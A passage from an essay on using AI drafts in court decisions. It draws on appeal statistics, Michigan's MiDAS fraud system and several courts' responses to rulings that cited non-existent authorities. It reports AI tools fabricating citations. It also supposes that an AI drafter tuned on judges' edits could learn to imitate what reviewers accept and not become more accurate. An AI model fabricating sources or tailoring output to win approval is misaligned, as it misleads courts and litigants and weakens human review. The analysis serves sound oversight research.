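US health insurers, which increasingly use AI to review requests, make far more decisions that people could challenge but usually don't. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, private insurers that cover older Americans under the Medicare programme refused all or part of 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

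KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives figures for 2025 that cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, but also include Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and plans that individuals buy on the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) instead covers insurers' refusals to pay for treatment that patients have already had.

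| Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, advance approval, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Federal marketplace, advance approval, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Federal marketplace, bills for treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | About a third |

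An appeal can succeed even when the insurer made no mistake, because the doctor may have left out a document the first time and supplied it on appeal. People also tend to appeal the denials that look most obviously wrong, so appeals of the others would probably succeed less often. But in the 2024 Medicare figures, appeals reversed about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. If one in five of the unchallenged denials was wrong, that would be more than 700,000, nearly twice the number reversed on appeal.

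Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of marketplace customers believed they had a right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Nobody has rechecked the insurance denials that patients accepted. Michigan's failed fraud-detection system is unusually informative because the state rechecked a large set of decisions that people had not challenged.

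From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The program sent each suspect a questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court's account in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, reproduced on FindLaw, the program found fraud if the person didn't return the questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

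Many never had a real chance to answer. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that people had ten days to reply to questionnaires sent to an online mailbox they might have had no reason to check. Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants, adds in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent fraud decisions, some about benefits paid as far back as 2007, to out-of-date addresses. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran, had collected $8,946 in benefits and received a bill for more than $50,000.

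Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases. People did not appeal the other 62,784, about 93% of the total. After public criticism, the agency reviewed all the unappealed cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had worked on after the computer raised them.

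Overall, the agency later decided that about 70% of the findings nobody appealed were wrong. The better-known figure of 93%, which Kohl and others apply to the whole system, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency also says that in most of the reversals the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. Intent is much harder for a program to determine from a database than an overpayment is.

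An even smaller share of the findings that people appealed held up, only 8% according to the state's auditor (Michigan Public, 2016). So the people who appealed had stronger cases on average, but most of those who stayed silent had good cases too. An official who took their silence as a sign that the findings were right would have been wrong more than twice as often as right.

People lost wages, tax refunds and in some cases their homes, and the state eventually paid $20 million to settle with about 3,000 of them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated a finding as final if the person hadn't protested within 30 days, even if they had never received the finding.

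Four claimants also sued officials over the questionnaires and notices. A trial judge found the questionnaires too vague about what the person had supposedly done wrong. In 2023, the Sixth Circuit nevertheless ruled that two supervisors were immune from the suit. The four had received notices and could have had a hearing before the state collected anything, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional. Still, the ruling suggests that a formal chance to object can help shield officials from liability even when hardly anyone uses it, which is a concern if party challenges are meant to serve as oversight.

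### Late and missing answers in lawsuits

Deemed admissions can have much the same effect on people without lawyers in court. Sandra Wheeler, the Texas mother who answered 64 requests two days late, at first lost custody of her daughter as a result. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that result, though it said people who represent themselves must follow the same rules as lawyers. The rule for withdrawing an admission depended partly on whether she had ignored the deadline deliberately or out of indifference, and a mistake that would look careless in a lawyer may be innocent in someone else. Nothing suggested Wheeler knew her answers were late, or that she had to ask the judge to let her withdraw the admissions.

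A warning would prevent some of these cases. Federal Rule 36 does not require the sender to explain what happens if the other side doesn't answer, but in *Diggs v. Keller* (1998), a federal court in Nevada held that prisoners without lawyers were entitled to a warning.

Both decisions help people who respond late or badly, or who would respond if they understood the stakes, but they don't help a debtor who never opens the envelope. Courts can usually relieve that debtor only after an employer starts withholding wages and the debtor comes forward to ask why.

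### What representation changes

Law professor Marc Galanter's *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead* (1974) gives the classic explanation of why some parties do better in court even when the rules treat everyone alike. Galanter distinguished "repeat players" such as insurers and landlords, who have many similar cases, from "one-shotters" such as a tenant facing eviction. A repeat player can draft the contract with future disputes in mind, hire specialists and get to know the court's staff. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one, whereas a tenant cares only about the home at stake.

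With AI drafts, a repeat player could use its flags in the same way. A landlord with 500 cases a year might concede a single rent figure but contest every draft interpretation of a repair clause that favoured the tenant. If the court later adjusted its system in response to flags, the system could apply the landlord's interpretation to tenants who had never faced that landlord in court. Galanter called his argument a set of speculations, and it gives no estimate of how large the advantage will be.

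A lawyer might offset some of this advantage, but comparing people with and without lawyers is misleading, since lawyers may pick the stronger cases. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports the first such trial in New York City's Housing Court. In it, 22% of tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of tenants without.

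By contrast, *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) found that an offer of help from a well-regarded Harvard student clinic made no statistically significant difference to whether claimants won their disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts, and delayed their cases by about two weeks. The study randomised the offers across 207 disputes (J-PAL, *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*).

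These results are compatible. Greiner and Pattanayak measured the effect of an offer, and many claimants who didn't get one found help elsewhere. Claimants in both groups had also been organised enough to contact the clinic, and roughly three-quarters won with or without its offer, which left limited room for improvement. The difference between the kinds of hearing may matter most. The administrative judge in these hearings questions the parties directly and is used to people without lawyers, so a claimant can win by answering truthfully, whereas a tenant in a housing court may lose a good defence by not knowing it exists.

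Trials of legal help for tenants facing eviction have also produced conflicting results. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared offers of full legal representation with referrals to limited help in a Massachusetts housing court, and found no significant difference in whether people kept their homes. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reported a companion trial in another court, where about two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. The courts, law offices and clients all differed between the two trials, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results.

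If the reading of the Massachusetts benefit hearings is right, a well-designed procedure can partly replace a lawyer. Basic party challenge is poorly designed for this, because the reviewer waits for the parties to identify errors. A reviewer could instead call the dismissed worker and ask whether she told anyone she would be absent, whom she told and whether she has a record of it. Ten minutes of questions might bring out the doctor's note that the draft omitted. But the reviewer would have to do this in every case with an unrepresented party, and each call would use up time the procedure was supposed to save.

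### Forms that people can use

A court could at least make it much easier to respond. The table of flags that worked for the subcontractor would be too hard for many people, who may not know what counts as a source or how a conclusion differs from a finding. The court could instead use a plain form to ask whether any date, amount or event in the draft is wrong, and whether the person sent in anything that the draft doesn't mention. The second question would help catch omissions, and staff could match answers to the first with passages in the draft.

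A challenge form should avoid the faults of Michigan's questionnaire, which didn't make clear what the person was accused of. A wrong tick could also count as proof of fraud. An answer on a challenge form should at most start a review. The court should send the draft both on paper and online, and check that the party's address is current before the deadline starts to run.

Better forms won't reach everyone. Some people will recognise the envelope and leave it unopened because they can't pay or because they assume they have already lost.

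### Appointing someone to look for errors

Another remedy is to appoint a challenger, a person who searches the draft for errors that hurt the missing party. The Los Angeles trial suggests how much time this would take. Ten minutes on each of 30,000 requests would come to 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs, compared with 2,000 hours at the present four minutes. For a court of that size, this is a small amount of work to avoid a thousand or so bad judgments. An AI assistant that quotes the file could reduce the time.

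The challenger should work for the absent party, not the court, because an advocate has more reason to look for errors than a neutral checker. A challenger who has only the creditor's papers can spot an expired claim but not a debt that the debtor paid in cash, so the challenger would do better to spend part of their time trying to reach the debtor by phone.

Lawyers who can do this for tenants or benefit claimants are scarce. *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, from Proof Over Precedent, describes how Memphis faced thousands of eviction cases a month and used a lottery to decide which tenants got legal help. A court with too few challengers could also assign them by lottery. This would be fair to people with equal claims, and it would let the court measure how many errors challengers find that the parties miss.

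### AI help for the weaker side

AI could help an unrepresented person check a draft decision at almost no cost, by comparing it with the exhibits and explaining in ordinary language what the court is about to decide. But AI also invents citations, and self-represented litigants accounted for more than half of the fabricated-citation incidents in the count that Cheong and colleagues cite. Someone who flags an invented case in a draft and offers another invented case in its place makes the reviewer's job harder, damages their own credibility, and may face a penalty.

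The count leaves out everyone who used AI to write a clear and accurate letter, so it can't show whether AI helps such people more than it harms them.

Having a lawyer doesn't guarantee access to good tools either. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence, which represents criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Ten of them had never used AI for work. They cited cost, office rules, poor results and above all confidentiality, since what a lawyer types into an outside AI service may lose its legal protection and be subpoenaed. One couldn't afford a subscription to a standard legal database, let alone an AI product built on it.

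A court-supplied tool could avoid some of these problems. The court could restrict it to the draft, the case file and a database of real decisions, and have it confirm every quotation before showing it, as the Los Angeles assistant does. The tool would still be safer on facts than on law, where the user may be unable to judge its suggestions.

The stronger side can also use AI. Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to use it to file more lawsuits, and filings in Los Angeles have been rising since 2022. A debtor who ignores one summons will probably ignore others, even with a good free assistant available. AI could therefore add more unanswered cases than it helps people answer.

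### Removing the penalty, or the case

Courts could stop penalising silence by parties without lawyers and accept their flags after the deadline. This would have helped the people in Michigan who learned of a fraud finding only when the state took their tax refund. However, the other side would have less certainty and may already have spent the money by the time a flag arrives. Errors would also still go uncorrected until someone came forward.

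In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to appeal again. Federal inspectors have suggested that this may lead insurers to review the first appeal more carefully, which might help explain why more appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid or the marketplace, as KFF notes. The patient or doctor still has to file that first appeal. For a draft decision, the equivalent would be a full human check whenever an unrepresented party hasn't replied.

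The agentic referee would exclude cases between unequal parties. That protects people from a procedure they can't use, but it would leave out a very large share of cases. Worledge and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly three-quarters of the 15 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. Excluding these people also helps them little if their cases get a four-minute check of the file instead.

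A court could decide passage by passage, rather than case by case, whether to rely on the parties to flag errors. In a dispute between a represented employer and a worker without a lawyer, the reviewer would check every passage that goes against the worker, flagged or not, and rely on the employer to flag errors in the rest. If half the draft went against the worker, this would reduce the checking by up to half. In a debt case where the debtor never responds, almost every passage goes against the debtor, so the reviewer would check nearly the whole draft.

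## How the reviewer decides a challenge

Even if the subcontractor is right that the draft award contradicts itself, the error stays in if the reviewer only glances at the flag and leaves the sentence unchanged. US district judges have made similar decisions for decades, whenever a party objects to a magistrate judge's report.

### Fresh review and lighter review

A district judge may ask a magistrate judge for a report on a dispositive motion, meaning one that could end all or part of a case. The magistrate judge studies the record, holds a hearing if needed, and writes a recommendation with reasons. Each side then has 14 days to object. The district judge decides afresh (de novo) any part that a party properly objected to and checks the rest only for clear error. The district judge may accept, reject or modify the report, or send it back with instructions, even if nobody objected.

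The magistrate judge rules directly on lesser motions, such as most discovery disputes. That ruling stands unless a party challenges it and shows that it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

The standard of review can decide the outcome. Suppose a draft values some drainage work at $60,000, the contractor flags the figure, and the evidence slightly favours $52,000. A reviewer deciding de novo would change the figure, but one looking for clear error would leave it, because a sensible person could have arrived at $60,000. When a party flags an AI draft, the review should be de novo, since no human has yet weighed the evidence.

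In de novo review, the judge may work from the record that the magistrate judge compiled, without holding a new hearing or starting from scratch. The Seventh Circuit wrote in 1989 that it saw "no reason to infer abdication from adoption," and the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona quoted that decision when it adopted a report. The Seventh Circuit's view is fair to judges who did the work. But the Arizona order says that the judge reviewed the record afresh and found the objections without merit, and a litigant can't tell from such a statement how long the review took.

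### How often judges change a report

The fullest count comes from Seron's *The Roles of Magistrates* (1985), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Seron sampled motions from nine districts in 1982, when parties had ten days to object.

| | Dispositive motions | Lesser motions |
|---|---|---|
| Motions sampled | 878 | 956 |
| Challenged by a party | 220 (25%) | 40 (4%) |
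| Standard of review if challenged | De novo | Clearly erroneous or contrary to law |
| Magistrate judge upheld if challenged | 79% | 60% |

Surprisingly, judges upheld a larger share of challenges under the stricter standard. Missing data partly explains this. Seven of the 40 challenges to lesser rulings have no recorded outcome, and judges upheld 24 of the other 33, or 73%. Parties may also have saved these challenges for plainly wrong rulings because they knew winning would be hard.

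Across the 878 dispositive motions, judges accepted 62% of the reports, rejected 2%, modified 1% and sent back 1%. For 28%, the docket did not show what the judge did, and most of the rest ended in other ways, such as a settlement. Without the unknown and other outcomes, the acceptance rate was 93%. Judges made only 39 recorded changes, so even if every one answered an objection, at most 18% of the 220 challenges are known to have led to a change.

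Parties challenged 13% of the reports in the Northern District of California and 44% in the Eastern District of North Carolina, where judges changed only six of 88. Prisoners' petitions and Social Security appeals made up 63% of the sample. Many prisoners have no lawyer and little to lose by objecting, so some of these challenges were probably weak.

A much smaller recent count, published on the legal commentary site JD Supra, covered civil cases filed in 2019 in the Norfolk and Newport News divisions of a Virginia federal court. It found 14 referrals for a report, excluding prisoner and Social Security cases. Parties objected in ten. The judge overruled nine of the objections and had not yet decided the tenth.

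The failure of all nine objections is weak evidence that judges have become more deferential since 1982. If each objection had an 18% chance of success, all nine would fail about one time in six. The same district judge had also made all 14 referrals. The frequency of objections is more striking, and suggests that litigants in ordinary civil cases, the kind Schwartz has in mind for the agentic referee, may contest a draft far more often than the 1982 average.

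### What a high adoption rate can mean

Suppose two courts each receive 100 flags on AI drafts. In the first, 20 of the flags are right, and the reviewer upholds those 20 and rejects the rest. In the second, 50 are right, but the reviewer looks closely at only some of the flags, upholds 20 of the correct ones, and rejects the rest. Both courts would report that they rejected 80% of challenges, close to the figure in Seron's study, even though the second left 30 flagged errors in place.

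A third possibility is that the drafter has learned what the reviewer will accept. Boyd and Sievert, in *Unaccountable justice*, found that district judges' preferences often constrain magistrate judges when they write reports. An AI system could learn to do the same if its developer tuned it on judges' edits. Judges would then change its drafts less and less, which might mean that the drafts had become legally sounder or only that the system had become better at imitating the judge.

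Two newer studies show why comparing courts doesn't settle the matter. *The Shadow Judiciary* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tuckert, 2020) examined ten years of summary judgment motions in the federal district court for Northern Georgia and found that a district judge's race, age and experience on the bench affected whether the judge adopted a magistrate judge's recommendation. A district judge's age doesn't change the quality of the magistrate judge's report, so this suggests differences between reviewers. But the same characteristics also affected which cases judges referred, so some judges may have received reports on harder cases.

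The other study, which Gelbach and Marcus wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States (2016), examines court appeals by people whom the Social Security Administration refused disability benefits. District judges in Brooklyn sent about 70% of these cases back to the agency, while magistrate judges in Little Rock sent back about 20%. After ruling out several other causes, Gelbach and Marcus suggested that part of the gap arises because the agency's own decisions are worse in some places than in others, rather than because some judges review more strictly.

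To tell good drafts from deferential review, a court needs to know which flags were right. It could have a panel of experienced lawyers decide each flag in closed cases without seeing the reviewer's ruling, then calculate the share of correct flags that the reviewer upheld and the share of mistaken flags that the reviewer rejected. In the example, the first court would score 100% on both measures, while the second would score 40% on correct flags and 100% on mistaken ones.

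Records that are easier to collect would help a little. The case system could log whether the reviewer opened the exhibit that a flag cited. Written reasons are less reliable evidence that the reviewer read the exhibit, because anyone can write a plausible defence of a draft without reading it. A reason is better evidence if it relies on something in the exhibit that neither the draft nor the parties mentioned.

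### The pull of a finished draft

A reviewer who takes every flag seriously may still lean towards the draft. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or answer to draw later judgments towards it, and magistrate judges have shown it. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 of them what they would award a badly injured accident victim. Some had first ruled on a plainly meritless motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Those judges awarded about $880,000 on average, while the others awarded about $1.25 million.

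That experiment involved a single number, and an AI draft gives a reviewer much more to rely on, including a structure, reasons and the appearance of being complete. But a draft is usually right about most things, and a reviewer who moves towards a good draft is learning from it. Reliance is a problem only when the reviewer keeps relying on the draft after a party has correctly flagged an error.

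In the Los Angeles trial of AI-assisted review, law students using a checklist missed a few of the assistant's mistakes. A reviewer deciding whether a site manager had authority to excuse a late notice has no checklist, and may rely more heavily on the answer already in the draft.

A court could directly measure how much a draft influences reviewers by preparing two drafts of the same closed case, one favoring the contractor and one favoring the subcontractor. It would give each draft to half of a group of reviewers, with the same record and equally strong flags against it. Any difference in how the two halves decided the disputed point would show how much the drafts influenced them.

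Reading the source material before the relevant part of the draft might weaken the effect. For the flag on the email's date, the reviewer could open exhibit 7 and write down the date before looking at sentence 2 of the draft. For the flag on reasoning, the reviewer could read what each party says about the site manager and reach a provisional view before reading the draft's reasoning. This takes hardly any longer, because the reviewer has to read the same material anyway.

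### When a ruling rests on authorities that do not exist

Three courts outside the United States have recently had to decide what to do with a ruling that cited false authorities. They were reviewing finished decisions, but a reviewer who upholds a citation flag faces the same choice between deleting the citation and deciding the question again.

The strictest answer came in July from the Supreme Court of India, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had allowed a bank's case against a company to proceed, citing six precedents. The judges looked up all six and found that three of the citations did not exist. The other three led to real decisions, one of them under the wrong name, but those decisions did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The bank said that its lawyers had never cited these cases and that the tribunal had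 found them through its own research.

An appellate tribunal had already upheld that ruling and repeated the list of six in its own judgment, apparently without opening any of them. Even a body whose job is to check decisions can rely too much on a draft. The Supreme Court of India set both decisions aside, expressed no view on who should win, and told the first tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. It declared that courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters it, whether or not the material affected the result.

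In South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge refused, and later ordered that the children stay where they were while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before a three-judge bench heard his challenge to the later order, his lawyers filed a table of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment, listing the incorrect citations beside the correct ones. In some places, the judgment gave the wrong reference for a real case. In others, it attributed a passage to a case that did not contain it. It also cited a nonexistent case in five paragraphs.

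The judges checked this list much as a reviewer should check a party's flags. Before the hearing, one of them, Opperman, had a court researcher check the entries. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and so did the senior librarian of the Johannesburg advocates' society. Both sides also accepted that the mother's junior barrister had not supplied the false references, although the acting judge's text said in places that she had.

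In *FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa upheld an acting judge's order even though the acting judge's reasoning cited a non-existent case. The majority held in a few pages that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman thought the father was entitled to have real law applied to his case. She put the acting judge's reasoning aside, went through the legal test and the facts herself, and also upheld the order. She did not find that the acting judge had used AI, but she called it the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case and thought the discrepancies called for a professional misconduct inquiry.

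Opperman's longer analysis found a problem that the shorter one missed. The order depended on "exceptional circumstances", which the majority took to include common but important circumstances. She pointed out that this seemed to conflict with a Supreme Court of Appeal ruling. A reviewer who checks only whether the outcome is right can replace one faulty reason with another.

The case closest to a ruling on over-reliance itself comes from Quebec. A care provider claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority, and a sole arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day contractual deadline. The award cited five nonexistent sources in support of its reasoning: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the Superior Court's decision in April was the first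 publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

The court relied on the arbitrator's duty to decide the case himself, because an error of law is not a ground for annulling an award in Quebec. According to machine-translated extracts published by Barry Sookman (2026), the judge reasoned that the arbitrator had probably delegated his decision and failed to review the result, since every authority behind the award was imaginary. The judge added that false references would not always justify annulment. A court should consider how serious the failing was and what effect it had, and an award might stand if the use of AI was minor and concerned a side issue.

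| Decision | When false authorities are fatal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of India | Always, however small their part | Set aside and sent back |
| Quebec Superior Court | When they are central to the reasoning | Annulled; new arbitrator |
| South Africa, majority | Not if the order is correct | Order upheld |
| South Africa, Opperman | Not if the order is correct when a court applies real law to the facts again | Order upheld |

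The arbitrator gives a different account. In a statement to a trade publication, quoted by Mayer Brown, he said that he reached and wrote the decision himself, then asked a legal AI tool for further authorities and trusted what it returned. If so, he was careless with the citations but did not delegate the decision. The award would read the same either way, so the court had to infer from it how he had worked. Adoption rates present the same difficulty. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI in an award with no hallucinations. As models invent fewer cases, courts will lose the clue that revealed this arbitrator's use of AI.

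For party challenge, Opperman's approach is the most useful of the four. India's rule makes sense for a published judgment, but discarding a whole draft because of one bad citation that a party caught in time would be wasteful. Deleting the citation and keeping the conclusion would be the opposite mistake. The Quebec judge thought a closer look at the authorities might have changed the arbitrator's mind. So if a correct flag removes the only support for a conclusion, the reviewer should decide that question again from real sources, even if the answer turns out the same.

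### Whether the reviewer must check what nobody flagged

Schwartz suggests that California's "reasonable steps" guidance may not require a judge to verify every passage personally. On her reading, vetting the software, having both parties review the draft and ruling afresh on their objections can together be enough. She says the guidance may need changing if it turns out to be stricter than that. Her reading is persuasive only for passages that a capable party had reason to challenge.

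Another objection is that judges have a duty to decide cases themselves. California's judicial ethics code forbids them to "abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter." Schwartz answers that the parties have consented, and that California's procedure for human referees can go further than hers. A South African precedent gives some support to the argument from consent. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitration award in 1999, as the arbitrator's assistant. The losing company complained when it found out. For South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, the deciding question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The court rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed that Milo would do substantive work, but it added that an assistant may never take over the decision.

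Nevada's benefit claimants give no such consent. Even with consent, the test in Milo's case is hard to meet for a passage the reviewer has never read. Opperman surveyed several countries' guidance and found that it generally accepts AI as a drafting aid if the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for the judgment. The Quebec judge compared AI tools to law clerks, who may help as long as the reasoning remains the decision-maker's own.

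These authorities suggest that a reviewer should read the whole draft and agree with its reasoning before signing it. They don't require a judge to repeat every search and open every exhibit, which a judge who relies on a trusted clerk doesn't do either. Reading a 20-page ruling takes far less time than verifying it, and may be enough to notice that sentence 6 contradicts sentences 4 and 5. As Schwartz describes the agentic referee, the judge decides only the challenged issues. The recent cases make this the hardest part of her proposal to defend.

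Checking that authorities exist and contain the words quoted from them is different, because it takes so little effort. In India, South Africa and Quebec, the false citations were discovered as soon as somebody looked them up. Mayer Brown notes that verifying a citation on a standard database takes minutes. Courts can have software do most of the checking before the parties receive the draft, and it's hard to see how skipping it could count as reasonable, whatever the parties flag.

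English arbitration law gives tribunals a further reason to check the authorities in a draft before they show it to anyone. As Mayer Brown explains, a party can challenge an award if the tribunal relied on invented authorities that the parties had no chance to address and this caused substantial injustice. Disclosing the draft would give them that chance. But a party loses its right to object if it could have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence and said nothing. If a tribunal sent out an unchecked draft, a party that failed to look up the authorities could therefore lose its right to object to those the tribunal's own system had invented.

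## Workload, random checks and learning from flags

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check one draft ruling in full. Checking 100 takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Under party challenge, the parties might contest 25 of the 100, the rate at which litigants challenged magistrate judges' reports in Seron's 1982 sample. If each challenged draft takes 25 minutes, because the reviewer must also read both sides' arguments, the challenges take 625 minutes. A full check of a random 5% of the other 75 drafts adds 75 minutes on average. The total is 700 minutes, 65% less than checking every draft.

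These minutes are assumed, and a court would have to time its own reviewers. The saving also shrinks quickly as parties contest more drafts.

| Drafts challenged, out of 100 | Reviewer's time | Saving over full review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 340 minutes | 83% |
| 25 | 700 minutes | 65% |
| 44 (the highest district in Seron's sample) | 1,156 minutes | 42% |
| 71 (the small Virginia count) | 1,804 minutes | 10% |
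| 79 | 1,996 minutes | None |
| 100 | 2,500 minutes | 25% more work |

If the reviewer also spends five minutes reading each draft that nobody challenged and the random check did not pick, the total at a 25% challenge rate rises to about 1,056 minutes. That still saves 47%, and it avoids having a judge sign a ruling without reading it.

The reviewer's workload also depends on volume. If easier drafting doubled both the number of motions and the share of rulings that parties contest, the reviewer would have 200 drafts and 100 challenges. The work would take 2,600 minutes, more than a full check of the original 100 drafts.

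### Whether AI is increasing filings

In US federal courts, people without lawyers filed about 23,000 civil cases a year from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that they filed 41,490 in fiscal year 2025 and that their share of all non-prisoner civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May.

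Each case also generates more docket entries, which include motions, responses and orders. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, the average number in the first 180 days had risen 38% in cases with a self-represented party and 23% in cases where lawyers represented both sides. These increases are the nearest thing to a measure of how much more parties might object, although nobody in these cases was objecting to a draft ruling. If the challenge rate also rose by 38%, from 25% to 34.5%, the reviewer would need 928 minutes for 100 drafts, still less than half the time for full review.

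Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. One is economic hardship, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. This fits the data poorly, because the number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Hardship could still lead more plaintiffs to do without a lawyer. The other explanation is that people began suing for themselves when federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025. This fits the rise in plaintiffs better, but the growth started before the cutbacks.

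Detecting AI in the documents themselves is difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method on filings known to contain AI hallucinations. They found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

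Tribunals that handle employment disputes report similar growth. Australia's Fair Work Commission expected its workload to have risen by more than 70% in three years. In *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*, its president, Hatcher (2026), inferred that AI was the main cause, because dismissal claims used to follow the state of the labour market and no longer do. In Britain, Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports judges' warnings that AI is adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. However, the judges call their evidence on complexity anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

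An increase in filings doesn't necessarily make them worse. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases ended in much the same ways as before, with slightly more settlements. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared individual complaints in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. Those with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the others. They were also more likely to come from first-time filers, so habitual litigants can't account for all of them. A reviewer should therefore expect some well-formatted, heavily cited flags that are wrong, from people who sincerely believe them. Lawyers also submit poor AI-drafted arguments. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot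 arguments".

### Fees, page limits and triage

A court could charge for flags and return the money if the reviewer upholds them. With a $50 fee, a party with $300 at stake would lose money on average by flagging an error unless the flag had at least a 14% chance of being upheld. A company with $60,000 at stake would need only about a one-in-1,200 chance. The fee would therefore discourage doubtful flags in small cases and almost none in large ones, although a bad flag takes the reviewer just as long in either. Setting the fee as a percentage of the disputed amount would remove that difference, but it would still deter parties who can't spare the money more than those who can. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about twice the median state fee, and that did not prevent the recent surge.

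Page limits are easy to impose, and they stop a party from winning by length alone, as the AI critic did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. But a lawyer can fit an objection into 150 words more easily than someone who has never written one. The warehouse worker might spend her page describing how her manager treated her and never mention the doctor's note. A form that starts with a field for the document would protect her better than a tighter page limit.

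Courts can also make whoever files a document do more of the checking. Since 20 October, the Fair Work Commission has required people who use AI to say so and to check that their documents are correct and relevant (*Use of AI in Commission cases*, 2026). Hatcher's March draft also required links to every cited case, but only from lawyers and paid agents, because people without representation might struggle to add them. The same division would be sensible for flags. A link lets the reviewer confirm a citation in seconds, and court staff could look up the cases cited without links.

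Triage means sorting flags or cases by how much attention they need. Staff can check whether a cited case exists and leave flags about reasoning to the reviewer. If software does the sorting, it should decide only the order in which a person reads the flags, because software that could reject flags might repeat the mistake in the draft.

Sorting whole cases is riskier. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or perhaps a new court that would handle the simplest ones mostly with AI. But they count a type of case as simple if, before AI, people often brought it without a lawyer. That includes employment discrimination and foreclosure cases, which can be legally difficult and matter a great deal to the people involved. A court that used this definition would tend to send self-represented people to the lighter procedure.

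Doing nothing also has drawbacks. *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So, 2026) reports that the tribunal has cut the time it gives parties to settle, which affects people who never used AI.

### Random checks of unflagged passages

Checking a random sample of the passages nobody flagged is the most direct way to estimate how many errors the parties miss.

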